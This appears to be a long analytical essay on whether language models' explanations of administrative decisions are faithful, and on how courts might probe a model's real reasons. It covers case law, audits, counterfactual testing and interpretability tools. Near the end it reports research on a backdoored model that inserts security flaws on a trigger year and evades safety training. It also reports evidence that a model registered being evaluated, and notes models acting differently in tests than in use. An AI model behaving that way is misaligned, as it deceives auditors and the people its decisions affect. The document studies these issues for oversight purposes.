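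Arunkumar V tested whether an explanation cites enough for the applicant to change the outcome. If several independent grounds each justify a refusal, the applicant has to overcome all of them, so an explanation must cite something relevant to each. If the grounds have a fact in common, citing that fact can be enough. In six of the seven sets of rules studied, at least 95% of the possible refusals with several grounds had no single correct reason that was enough. The study counted every possible combination of facts equally, so these figures don't show how many real applicants are in this position.

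The study covered 20 language models. Among explanations that stated at least one true reason in full, 37% did not give the applicant enough to change the outcome. The strongest commercial models gave enough in 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons. But even among these and other models that reasoned before answering, most fell below 80% when there were four or more independent grounds for refusal. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal reduced the problem in the open models that had room to improve.

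A language model asked to judge whether the stated reasons were correct approved nearly all of them, so this check was almost useless for finding the defective explanations. A strong model did find the failures when asked whether following the explanation would work. A senior official who reviews drafts could make the same mistake. She might confirm that the illness is not on the municipality's list and approve the letter without asking what would happen if the parent came back with better medical evidence.

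A caseworker may also stop at the first ground she finds, perhaps because one is enough to close the file. The study didn't test people, so it doesn't show whether language models make this mistake more or less often than officials do.

### Has anyone given people and models the same test?

No published study appears to have given people and language models the same test of whether their explanations name what influenced them, which limits any comparison between human and machine self-report. The experiment using the two generals' appeal comes close, since federal judges, law students and GPT-4o all decided the case. But the researchers compared what changed the decisions and did not test whether GPT-4o's opinions mentioned those influences.

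The human and AI studies with the most similar methods are both from 2025 and share an author, Adam Morris. One compared how much weight people gave to different features of a home with how much they said they gave. The other, described by Plunkett and colleagues, did the same for language models. But the people already had their preferences before the study, while the models had just learned theirs in training. A preference for a quiet street that a person has held for years may be easier or harder to report than a weight that a model learned from a few thousand examples.

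The rates from other experiments are hard to compare directly. None of the 52 shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings, whereas Young found acknowledgements of the hint in the models' chains of thought in 69.7% of the cases where it changed their answers. But a sentence about a professor's opinion is much easier to notice than the position of a pair of stockings, and there was no transcript of the shoppers' thoughts. A judge's written opinion corresponds more closely to a model's final answer, where acknowledgements appeared much less often. Judges also have a reason not to mention sympathy, because they know it should not affect a ruling, and this reason has no clear equivalent in a quiz with planted hints.

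In experiments on models, researchers can identify which answers a hint probably changed, but in experiments on people they can only estimate how many decisions changed.

A fair test would have to use the weaker design for both caseworkers and models. Suppose caseworkers decide 200 files about the same illness, and a random half of the files contain a note that the parent complained about the municipality. They refuse 60 of the 100 files with the note and 45 of the 100 without it, so the note probably caused at least about 15 refusals. If the caseworkers cite the complaint as a reason in only 6 refusal letters, they admitted its influence in at most 6 of those 15 cases, or 40%. A model could then decide the same 200 files once each and write its own letters, and readers who didn't know who wrote each letter could count the admissions in both sets.

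Without such a test, the evidence cannot show whether officials or language models report their reasons more faithfully. Zerilli's standard, which judges a machine's explanations against those of officials, has the same gap. Mayne and colleagues have measured how much a language model's explanations help others predict its simple yes-or-no decisions, but nobody has measured how much a caseworker's letters help others predict her next decision.

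## Who answers for a reason that a machine wrote?

Some critics would still find something missing even if a language model reported its reasons perfectly accurately. Unlike a language model, a caseworker who gives the parent a reason commits herself to it, and her superiors or a court can question her about it, overrule her or discipline her.

### What a reason commits its author to

Schauer argues that giving a reason commits the person who gives it, because reasons are general. Someone who gives a reason, he wrote, typically provides "a rule, principle, standard, norm, or maxim broader than the decision itself" (quoted in Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach's *The Case Against Explainability*, 2023). Suppose the caseworker refuses the parent because the child attends school four days a week. Her reason covers every child who does the same. If she then pays another family whose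 child also attends four days a week, she has to point to a relevant difference or admit that the first reason was wrong. If she had refused without giving a reason, she could have decided the next case as she liked.

Giving a reason does not create this commitment on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that people do not normally feel bound by their own past decisions, unless someone has relied on them or come to expect the same again. Law, like some other practices, gives past decisions special weight. An authority that has to treat like cases alike therefore owes the next family consistency, whether a person or a machine drafted the first letter.

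Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, adds the psychological claim that people adjust their later conduct to fit the reasons they have given. Some of the evidence comes from follow-ups to the experiment with swapped photographs. When participants chose between the same two faces again, those who had defended the wrong face kept choosing it. In another study, people rated a policy statement, and the researchers then falsely told some of them that they had taken the opposite position. Many did not notice and explained why they held it. The new attitude often lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

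A person's false explanation of her own decision can become true. Peters imagines a recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has an incentive to make experience count from then on. Explanation software such as LIME has no such effect on the model it describes. If the software attributes a prediction of reoffending to age when the model actually used ethnicity, the model will keep using ethnicity until a programmer notices.

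This kind of self-correction helps later applicants more than the first one. If the caseworker acted out of irritation but cited school attendance, the parent received a false explanation. Later families then face a rule about attendance that the caseworker adopted to match her letter. Peters also infers that people's stated reasons are mostly reliable, because complaints about inconsistency are rare. But someone has to compare several decisions to notice an inconsistency, and a parent normally sees one letter.

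Peters was writing about separate programs that explain a model from outside. A language model's written reasons do influence the rest of the same conversation, but they don't affect the next file unless someone arranges it. A municipality could arrange this by adding the reason about attendance to the model's instructions. The instruction would then push the model toward consistency, much as the recruiter's incentive does, but a person would have decided that this reason should govern later cases.

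### Four purposes of giving reasons

Wasserman Rozen and her co-authors make a broader argument against explanations from machines. They find four purposes for giving reasons in law. Giving reasons leads to better and fairer decisions, because someone who has to write out her grounds thinks more slowly and carefully. It helps the losing party challenge the result. It respects both the person affected and the decision-maker as people who act for reasons. It also strengthens the deciding body's authority by making its decisions easier to accept and giving guidance for the future.

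On their account, AI explanations fail to serve the first three purposes. A caseworker worries about her reputation and about being reversed on appeal, but an algorithm does not, so having to explain a result cannot make it more careful. A machine has no human agency for an explanation to respect, and they doubt that it can acknowledge anyone else's. They argue that methods like SHAP do not help people challenge decisions, because most people cannot read the clues these methods produce for engineers, and an organisation in dispute with a customer has an incentive to choose flattering ones.

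AI explanations serve the fourth purpose almost too well. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. Language models can write convincing explanations even for wrong answers. Such explanations make people more willing to accept a decision without improving the decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that a right to an explanation could sometimes do more harm than good.

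Their argument is strongest for the first purpose, and it applies most clearly when no person is involved. An official who has to defend the letter on appeal still has a reputation to lose, which may make her check the draft. They accept that explanations might influence designers and others around a model, but expect the effect to be small. Its size depends partly on the rules, since a municipality that loses money or cases over bad letters will probably put pressure on whoever chose the software.

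The argument about challenging decisions has held up less well. It concerned charts that few laypeople could understand, whereas a language model can write a letter that any parent can follow and take to a lawyer. Models' explanations are often unreliable, but that is a problem of accuracy, whether or not a human made the decision. The law restrains juries without requiring them to give reasons, as the paper points out, so it could find other ways to restrain machines too.

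### Does a predicted judgment have a rationale?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, asks what would be missing if an AI judge never made a mistake. The argument uses two imaginary creatures. The first, a Martian borrowed from Dennett, knows physics so well that he can predict every word a human judge will write from the movements of particles. The second, a "syntax monster", makes equally perfect predictions from patterns in earlier texts and in the parties' filings. In each creature's world, people decide to replace human judges with it.

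Suppose the monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The only true answer is that certain strings of characters occur with certain frequencies in certain other texts, which doesn't even attempt to justify the ruling. A human judge who answered only that she had missed lunch would also give Tom no justification. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that any AI system whose results rest on statistical correlations has this defect, however advanced it becomes.

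The monster could replace an economist, because the economist's market forecasts already rest on correlations. A newspaper could print the monster's prediction of a critic's next book review, because on this account the reasons behind the review do not matter. A judgment is different because judges are legally expected to base the result on reasons that are at least meant to justify it.

The argument about the monster may not apply to real AI systems. The Martian could describe a human judge as nothing but moving particles, and nobody would conclude that she has no legal reasons. Similarly, describing a language model as a set of correlations does not by itself rule out that legal considerations play a role at a higher level. In the two generals' appeal, GPT-4o's decisions changed when the researchers changed the precedent, as they should if they were partly based on it. This doesn't prove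 that the model treated the precedent as a reason, but it is stronger evidence than Tom gets from the monster.

The argument works better against a system that only forecasts what a court would do. If a municipality refused the parent because software predicted that the appeal body would uphold the refusal, the municipality would have relied on a forecast of how someone else would apply the statute without applying the statute itself.

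### Is there a right to a human decision?

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people have a general right to have a human decide their case. He considered several foundations for such a right, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and harm to others, and found none sufficient. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, he sees no intrinsic moral objection to automated government decisions and would limit them on technical and practical grounds.

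Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A prediction tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 people to whom it gives a 20% risk of reoffending do reoffend. In his essay for the magazine Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he warns that individual appeals can increase errors. If mostly wealthy parents challenge their children's low grades, and human reviewers wrongly raise some of them, the grades become less accurate overall. He therefore wants reviewers to examine how the tool performs across all cases and how it could improve.

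Calibration is a demanding standard for predictions because later events show whether they came true, but nothing that happens later will settle whether the child's illness was "serious" in the sense of the Danish statute. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Cox, 2026), Courtney Cox makes the related criticism that the debate over a right to a human decision has neglected uncertainty about what a judge ought to do. Human judges also struggle to explain themselves in such cases. But when the law leaves a question open, a court can at least ask the official why she settled it as she did and hold her to her answer.

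### When the institution is the author

Defenders of machine-written reasons can reply that the municipality gives the parent her reasons, whoever drafts the letter. Slosser and Olsen rely on this point when they treat the institution's justification as the only one that matters. *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk*, a blog post on authorship, applies it to courts. Readers know that an appeal court's opinion expresses a view that several judges could accept, and that a clerk may have drafted all of it. The signature shows who had power over the text. The post contrasts this with scholarship, where readers expect the named author to have done the thinking.

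*Judicial Accountability* (Bernstein, 2025) says that accountability involves reasoned decision-making and justifying the result to others who can evaluate, influence or override it. An appeal body can overrule the municipality, and voters can replace its councillors, without knowing what software the municipality used, so using a model leaves these powers intact. But it may weaken reasoned decision-making, since there may be no official who did any reasoning.

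Courts can hold an organisation responsible for what its software writes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could book flights and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. He relied on this advice and booked. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him.

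An Australian court reached a very different result in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office had sent Mr Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept about A$839,000, described as including interest, if he paid by the end of January 2015. An officer had entered some details into a computer system, which generated the letter from a template. Mr Pintarich paid on time, but the tax office then demanded more interest and argued that it had never decided to waive it.

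The Full Court of the Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had not concluded that the taxpayer should be excused from paying the interest, so the letter did not record a decision. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how authorities now make them, and that an authority should not be able to disown a letter it sent by pointing to what was or was not in an official's mind.

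*Pintarich* counts against the claim that the institution always stays answerable. The tax office chose the software, wrote the template and sent the letter, but the lack of human thought protected the office and left the taxpayer with the cost. If a court applied the majority's reasoning to the parent's case, the municipality could disown a model's letter awarding compensation because no official had meant to award it. But the parent could also use that reasoning to argue that, if no official had considered her application, the municipality still owed her a decision.

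The ruling concerned one letter and one kind of power. Australian migration and social security statutes avoid the difficulty by treating a computer's decision as that of the responsible minister or official. That person is then answerable for the decision, even if no one has thought about the case.

### Signing without reading

Other Australian cases require officials to think for themselves. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) uses them to argue that thinking is a duty some officials may not delegate. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider people's written representations about an Aboriginal heritage site near a planned bridge, but relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to know what the representations contained and form his own view of them. Justice Kiefel reasoned that someone who reads only a summary is considering another person's view.

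Pasquale would apply this to an official who signs a language model's draft, but accepts that nobody can expect a minister to read every page. In *Carrascalao* (2017), a minister cancelled two men's visas, and the documents before him ran to more than 700 pages. The evidence showed that he had spent at most 43 minutes on both cases, and the court inferred that he could not have given them proper consideration. A parent's lawyer could make a similar argument from computer records of when an official opened and signed each file, without knowing anything about the model.

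American law gives the lawyer fewer grounds for a challenge, because it puts more weight on whether an official explained a decision than on whether she considered it. A federal agency must state a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Courts can set aside arbitrary decisions, but *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) points out that scholars of that test have assumed the decision-makers are human. A well-written machine draft may therefore pass a test meant to show that somebody reasoned. British and Australian courts can also intervene when an official relies so heavily on a tool that she no longer exercises her own discretion, but Pasquale reports that American law has no such doctrine.

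Nevada planned to have a Google AI service read the transcripts and evidence from unemployment benefits hearings and draft the rulings, so that each case would take five minutes instead of three hours. A human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it. But a Nevada court that hears a further appeal cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If a referee signs a draft that gets the facts wrong, the court may have to accept findings that no person made.

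Human review of an algorithm's output is a weak safeguard if the reviewers do it badly, and Solove and Matsumi (2024) conclude that they often do. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, adds that requiring such review can make matters worse by making a faulty tool look acceptable and shifting the blame to the reviewer. The caseworker who signs the parent's letter may take responsibility for errors that she had neither the time nor the information to catch.

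The legal scholar Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale discusses, has considered "thoughtfulness audits" to check how much officials think, but warns that rubber-stamping is hard to define and that audits cost money. He also thinks rubber-stamping can be justified, for example when an overworked body has no better way to reach decent decisions. Pasquale accepts automation in simple cases where little is at stake, such as a fine for driving through a red light on camera or an application for a fishing licence. Compensation for a parent who has given up work is different, because the stakes are high and deciding what counts as "serious" requires judgement.

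### What happened to the Dutch families

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the best-known case in which officials could not give the reasons behind a machine's output. For most of the 2010s, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to find possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. Cofone writes in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that the algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims were not told why the scores were high. More than 26,000 families were wrongly accused.

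Cofone argues that authorities must still defend their reasoning when they use AI, but that AI can make this harder. A Dutch official could read a family's file and list real defects in it, such as a missing signature. She could not explain why she was examining this family's claim and not a neighbour's with the same defect. Her letter could accurately report the missing signature and still omit the family's nationality, which may have been the reason their claim was examined.

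The institution eventually answered for the affair. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021, and the state set up a compensation scheme. By then many families had spent years in debt, and some had lost their homes. Liability of this kind depends on someone discovering the pattern, which was difficult because neither the families nor the officials knew what had produced the scores.

People also caused much of the damage. The tax authority demanded back a whole year's benefits over small mistakes, and until 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law. Officials and judges could explain their reasons for that policy. The affair therefore supports requiring someone to know the grounds for a risk score, but it gives little reason to think that human reasons alone would have protected families.

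### Justifying the whole system

If one letter reveals so little, the authority could instead justify the system that produces all of them. *Explanation < Justification* (Gillis and Simons, 2019) proposes this, though mainly for private companies. It defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must justify its conduct to another and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. A king who fears a revolt may behave well, but he is not accountable, because he does not have to justify his conduct to his subjects.

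On this view, an institution must justify how it designed and used its decision procedure, including its aims and the data it chose. It should do so mainly to regulators with enough information, money and power to act. A person who receives an explanation of their own result usually has none of these. Gillis and Simons think that technical explanations for individuals can distract from these more important choices. In the Dutch affair, a regulator with access to the model could have asked why nationality was among its inputs, without waiting for a family to complain.

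In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk reaches a similar conclusion by asking who gains power from an explanation. She imagines a child protection system that gives counterfactual explanations, telling parents to move house or stop drinking if they want to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and no way to judge whether the advice made sense. Such explanations also make a refusal look like the applicant's fault, when the more important question may be whether officials set the threshold in the right place. Pamuk prefers a justification of the whole system, in terms the public can understand and by standards that citizens have settled politically.

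Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, turns ideas like these into rules for American courts. The problem is pressing because federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo wants each agency to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI system it uses in a decision. The dossier would document the system's purpose, testing, monitoring, and the version used, and would become part of the official record that courts examine when they review the decision.

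Under the second proposal, an agency would have to follow the procedures for changing a rule when a new version of a model in effect amends the rule that the agency applies. Suppose the Danish municipality runs 500 old files through a new version and 40 of them come out differently. The statute has not changed, but the meaning of "serious" has changed for 8% of the families, and somebody ought to decide whether that change is right.

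Finally, Caputo proposes that courts defer to audits. American judges used to defer to agencies because of their expertise. Under this proposal, they would instead check whether an agency had audited its AI system against set standards of accuracy, fairness and quality, and be more willing to uphold its decisions if it had. Because one audit can cover thousands of decisions, Caputo expects oversight to cost less as a share of the work.

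This protects people as a group better than it protects any one of them. Suppose an audit finds that the municipality's model decides 97% of applications correctly. The model still gets 300 out of 10,000 wrong, and a court that defers to the audit may be less willing to look closely at those 300. The parent needs a way to show that her application is one of them. A judge could reasonably accept the audit as evidence that the municipality chose a sound system and still examine whether this child is seriously ill.

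The quality of a dossier also depends on the authority that fills it in. The Netherlands already has a national framework for public bodies' algorithms and a public register of them. But Gemeente.nu, a news site for municipalities, reports in *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) that officials often don't know the framework or find it too complex, and that entries in the register are incomplete. Algorithms that municipalities buy from outside are especially likely to be overlooked.

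Even the agency now responsible for childcare benefits has left one of its algorithms off the register. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the agency has used it since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay large sums, so that it can offer them help. In May 2025, the Dutch Court of Audit found serious flaws. It worried that what parents told their advisers could end up in fraud investigations, because colleagues who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. An audit that measured only how well the algorithm found parents in need would have missed this danger. In Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026), the Dutch government's economic research bureau recommends evaluating the algorithm, the human decisions and the resulting action together.

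### Can anyone test the commitment?

Schauer's reason-giver commits herself to treating like cases alike, but the parent has little means of checking whether she keeps to it. With a model, the municipality can check directly. Suppose the refusal letter gives as its reason that the child attends school at least four days a week. The municipality can collect old files about similar illnesses, run them through the same version of the model and measure:

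consistency rate = files decided as the stated reason implies ÷ files to which the reason applies

If the reason applies to 100 files and the model refuses 88 of them, the rate is 88%. That figure means little without a comparison, because the model might refuse almost everyone. The municipality should therefore change only the attendance in the same 100 files, so that each child now attends one day a week, and run them again. The two invented results below have very different meanings:

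| Model | Refusals at four days a week | Refusals at one day a week |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 88 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Second model | 88 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Attendance hardly affects the first model's decisions, so the letter cites a reason that does not govern them. The second model's decisions come much closer to following the stated reason. As with other tests of this kind, the municipality would have to run each file several times and reword some files without changing the facts.

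The second model paid 12 families despite good attendance. Some of the children may attend only because a nurse goes with them, a relevant difference that a careful caseworker would accept. Other payments may simply be inconsistent. Software can list the exceptions, but a lawyer has to judge which of them the statute justifies, so even a test of consistency requires someone to interpret the law. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the rule is good, since a model can apply a bad rule to every family alike.

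Such tests show how a model behaves now, but a commitment is about future behavior. When researchers swapped the sexes in the swerving-car case, GPT-5.2's answer no longer followed the principle it had stated. The researchers could show the inconsistency, but they could not hold the model to the principle. A municipality, however, can bind itself by adopting the attendance rule as its own policy, testing every new version of the model against it before use, and reopening the cases of families whom the model had refused in breach of it. The parent would then have a promise from a municipality she can take to court, and a better way of checking it than she has ever had with a caseworker.

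## When would evidence from inside a model matter in a legal dispute?

Whether a court would learn anything useful from looking inside a model depends on what the parties disagree about. In a dispute about the merits, only the quality of the justification matters. If the parent appeals to a body that can decide her application afresh, that body reads the medical file, applies the statute and awards or refuses the compensation. The comparison with human decision-makers is most convincing here. The appeal body needs neither an account of the model's computation nor a scan of the caseworker's brain, because neither would help it decide whether the illness is serious.

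A sound justification doesn't settle a dispute about the real reason for a decision. The parent may claim that the municipality acted in bad faith, or that it counted something irrelevant against her, such as where she lives. A refused borrower may claim that the lender's notice lists factors its system never used. Courts developed the law of pretext for disputes like these. Some courts also let a flawed decision stand if the authority would have reached the same result without the flaw, so they have to find out whether the flaw changed the result.

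If a municipality refuses a parent money that she can win in an appeal on the merits, she rarely needs to prove why it refused. But her case may depend entirely on the real reason if the court can only quash the decision for a legal error, or if the statute lets the authority choose between several lawful results. Appeals on the merits also do little for families who never appeal. If a model penalises everyone in one district, a successful appeal corrects only one family's decision.

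### Matching the tools

Lawyers who want to know why a caseworker refused an application can use several kinds of evidence, and most have a rough equivalent for a language model:

| Evidence | Caseworker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Emails, notes and managers' instructions | Logs of the file, the instructions, the model version and any written reasoning |
| Comparison of cases | Her decisions on similar files | The same file with one fact changed |
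| Questioning | Cross-examination under oath | Follow-up questions to the model, and cross-examination of the staff who set it up |
| Internal processes | Brain imaging | Tracing of features and circuits |

The other methods depend on the logs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists audit trails too poor for a forensic review among the typical failures of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. If an agent searched a database before refusing the parent, a log containing only her file and the letter omits a step that may have decided the case.

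Comparing cases works better with a model than with a person, because an expert can rerun the parent's own file. But a model faces no penalty for an incomplete or false answer, so questioning it is less useful than questioning a person. The parent's lawyer would probably learn more by cross-examining the employee who wrote the model's instructions.

### Testing the parent's refusal

Suppose the refusal letter says that the municipality turned the parent down because of the child's prognosis: doctors expect a recovery within a year. The parent suspects that her address on a large housing estate counted against her. An expert obtains the file and the same version of the model, and runs four versions of the file 100 times each, since the software picks its words partly at random. These figures are invented:

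| Address in the file | Doctors expect recovery | Doctors expect no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Housing estate | 80 refusals | 77 refusals |
| Street of detached houses | 40 refusals | 8 refusals |

The parent's real file produces 80 refusals. That number barely falls when the expert changes only the prognosis, the reason stated in the letter, but it halves when she changes only the address, which is irrelevant under the statute.

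With 100 runs per version, chance can easily produce a difference of three, but a drop of 40 is far too large to be chance. The margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the true effect of the prognosis on this file could be from zero to about 14 points. The expert would need roughly 800 runs of each version to reduce the margin to 4 points.

The parent received only one refusal, and she has to show that the address affected that one. The test gives a minimum probability:

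share of refusals that depended on the address ≥ (80 − 40) ÷ 80 = 50%

Civil courts in common-law countries usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so this figure alone would leave her exactly at that threshold. The weak effect of the prognosis would strengthen her case by casting doubt on the reason given in the letter.

### Where changing the facts falls short

The effect of one fact can depend on another. A poor prognosis cuts refusals from 40 to 8 for a family in a detached house but hardly changes them for families on the estate, so an expert who changed only the prognosis in the parent's file would conclude that the model practically ignores it. This pattern is worse for the municipality than either single change suggests. Finding the interaction took four versions of the file. A file with 20 facts, each with two possible values, has more than a million versions,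 and even testing the facts only in pairs would require 190 tables like the one above.

An altered file can also be unrealistic. If the expert writes that doctors expect no improvement but leaves in a note that the child has stopped taking medication and is back at school full time, the model may do as a sensible caseworker would and give the new prognosis little weight because it conflicts with the note. The expert can rewrite the whole file to make it consistent, but then several facts change at once and she can't tell which one mattered. Changing the address has a similar problem if the name of the local school still reveals where the family lives.

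A test may show that the address affects the model's output without showing why. The model may associate the estate with fraud, or it may be taking into account a special school next door, which makes care at home less necessary and would be a lawful consideration. The expert can check the second explanation by adding or removing the school, but only if she thinks of it.

Finally, a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Anyone who tested it only with the earlier date would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A supplier could build a hidden trigger of this kind to pass audits, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise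 emissions tests, though there is no reason to expect one in software for family benefits.

### What tracing can add to a single case

In the experiment with the two dates, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Evidence from inside a model could also suggest which of the 20 facts to test together, or show that the address activates a feature for fraud and none for schools. The expert could then check either lead by changing the file.

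She needs access to the model's internal activity to get this evidence. A municipality that rents a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have that access, so a court might have to order the supplier to cooperate.

Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer, a method that produces a graph for a single prompt. It replaces part of the model with a substitute made of features that people can label, and estimates how strongly each feature influences later features and the next token. The substitute only approximates the original, so the graph may cover only part of the mechanism. The method also holds the model's attention patterns fixed, and these determine which earlier words the model draws on. In the parent's case, the graph might show what the model inferred from her address, but not why it drew on the address more than on the hospital's letter.

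Each of these graphs explains a single token, so a municipality could make its decisions easier to trace by having the model answer "pay" or "refuse" in one word before writing anything else. But that would give up the chain of thought, which often makes a model's answers more accurate and which an investigator can read.

Even a successful analysis is usually incomplete. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for. Suppose the expert finds a group of features that respond to the estate. She runs the parent's file again, but replaces the activity of these features with the activity they show when the address is a street of detached houses. In this invented example, refusals fall from 80 to 50:

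share of the address effect that passes through these features = (80 − 50) ÷ (80 − 40) = 75%

The other quarter of the effect takes an unidentified route. This gap is a bigger problem for the municipality than for the parent. She only has to show that her address influenced the refusal, and tracing three-quarters of the effect is enough for that. If the municipality wants to prove that nationality played no part, it has to rule out every route, including those in the part of the computation that nobody can explain.

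The features may also be the wrong ones. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on how to test claims about models' self-explanations, describes a known illusion in which replacing internal activity can change the output through a parallel pathway that was dormant during the original decision. The expert would then have created a new cause of the refusal and mistaken it for the original one. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the effect of replacing randomly chosen components of the same size, and repeating the analysis with different settings and reworded inputs.

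Lawyers could question the expert using criticisms that interpretability researchers have made of their own field's methods. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) asks which alternative explanations remain compatible with the evidence. *Position* (2026), which audits ten well-known interpretability papers, argues that researchers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. An expert who can't say what she assumed about the model is poorly placed to testify about why it refused the parent.

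### Turning internal activity into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that produces evidence a judge could read without technical training. It uses two language models. The first takes a model's internal activity at some point in a text, which is a long list of numbers, and describes it in plain English. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the original activity.

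The researchers applied this to Claude, including on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of programming skill. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that on 26% of the problems, the descriptions indicated that the model had registered it was being evaluated. In real conversations with users, the figure was below 1%. For the parent, a similar description from when the decision was made might mention a deprived neighbourhood that the letter leaves out.

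That would be a good lead but poor proof. According to the same post, the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the model examined, so an auditor needs to confirm them independently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their findings about Claude as case studies and support them with other methods. They also tested the method on a model they knew was misaligned because it had been made that way. AI agents with access to the descriptions investigated that model more successfully than agents with other tools.

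Nobody has such a known answer for an ordinary refusal. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a separate check of the method, does not classify even an implausible description as false. If the description says that a recipe is about dogs, it is probably wrong about the computation, but the researchers can't rule out that the model represented something to do with dogs. A court would face the same uncertainty with a plausible description. Even a correct description shows only that the model represented the neighbourhood, not whether this affected the refusal.

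### The brain scan in *Semrau*

American courts have already had to decide how to treat evidence from inside a person's head. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of billing public health insurance for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. He said he had acted in good faith and found the billing codes confusing, so the case depended on what had been in his mind.

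To support his account, Semrau offered the results of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen to estimate activity in different parts of the brain. Steven Laken, who ran a company that sold such scans as lie tests, scanned him twice on one day in December 2009. The result of the first scan, on the main billing charges, was "not deceptive", and the result of the second, on charges about a test for involuntary movements, was "being deceptive". Laken blamed fatigue and repeated the second scan two weeks later with shorter questions, and Semrau passed. The trial court refused to admit the evidence, and the jury convicted Semrau on three counts.

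In *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012), the federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on two independent grounds. One was Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires experts to use reliable methods and apply them reliably. Laken reported accuracy of 86% to 97% in laboratory studies, although a later study of his had reached only 71%. Participants had typically pretended to steal a ring or a watch, with a small payment if they got away with the lie. Nobody knew the error rate for people facing prison over conduct from years before. That rate may be impossible to establish, because in a real case often only the accused knows whether he is lying.

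Semrau's test also differed from those in the research. He was 63, while the research participants were 18 to 50, and none of the studies had used a third scan to settle a conflict between the first two. The judges worried that an expert could keep scanning until the client passed. Suppose a liar has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of passing any one scan. If the scans are independent, his chance of passing at least one of three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

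The other ground was Rule 403, under which a court may exclude relevant evidence if it is much more likely to mislead the jury than to help it. Semrau's lawyer had arranged the scans without telling the prosecution, so a bad result would not have harmed the defence. The judges were also wary of using a machine to support a witness's credibility, which jurors are supposed to judge themselves. The result also covered all of Semrau's answers together. A 2010 report by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee reproduces the cross-examination, in which the prosecutor asked Laken whether Semrau had answered particular questions truthfully and Laken said he didn't know.

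The court accepted that some future technology might be reliable enough to admit, in a passage quoted in Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. It did not hold that brain evidence is irrelevant in principle. *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012), a commentary from Stanford Law School, describes the decision as right given what was then known.

### Which objections carry over to models?

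Laken conceded that his scan showed only what Semrau believed while he was in the scanner, not what he had been thinking when he sent the bills. With a model, an expert can reproduce the original computation and examine it, provided the municipality has kept the file, the settings and the exact version. Researchers can also validate their methods on models in which they have planted a known reason. Unlike with Semrau, they can then alter the part they suspect and see whether the decision changes.

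Other objections apply fully. No one has measured how often tracing gives the wrong answer about a municipality's real refusals. A model with a planted reason may differ from the municipality's software as much as a student with a borrowed watch differs from a man accused of fraud. An expert who can choose among several tracing methods and many settings has more chances to pick a favourable result than Laken had with three scans. A court could reduce this risk by making the parties agree on the method before anyone runs it and disclose every result.

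The evidence must also concern the parent's refusal. The Tennessee report noted that most early brain studies compared group averages, which are weak evidence about any one person. Much circuit research similarly combines results from many prompts to find how a model performs a type of task. A circuit that explains how the model usually handles prognoses may have contributed little to this family's letter.

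### The law's everyday psychology

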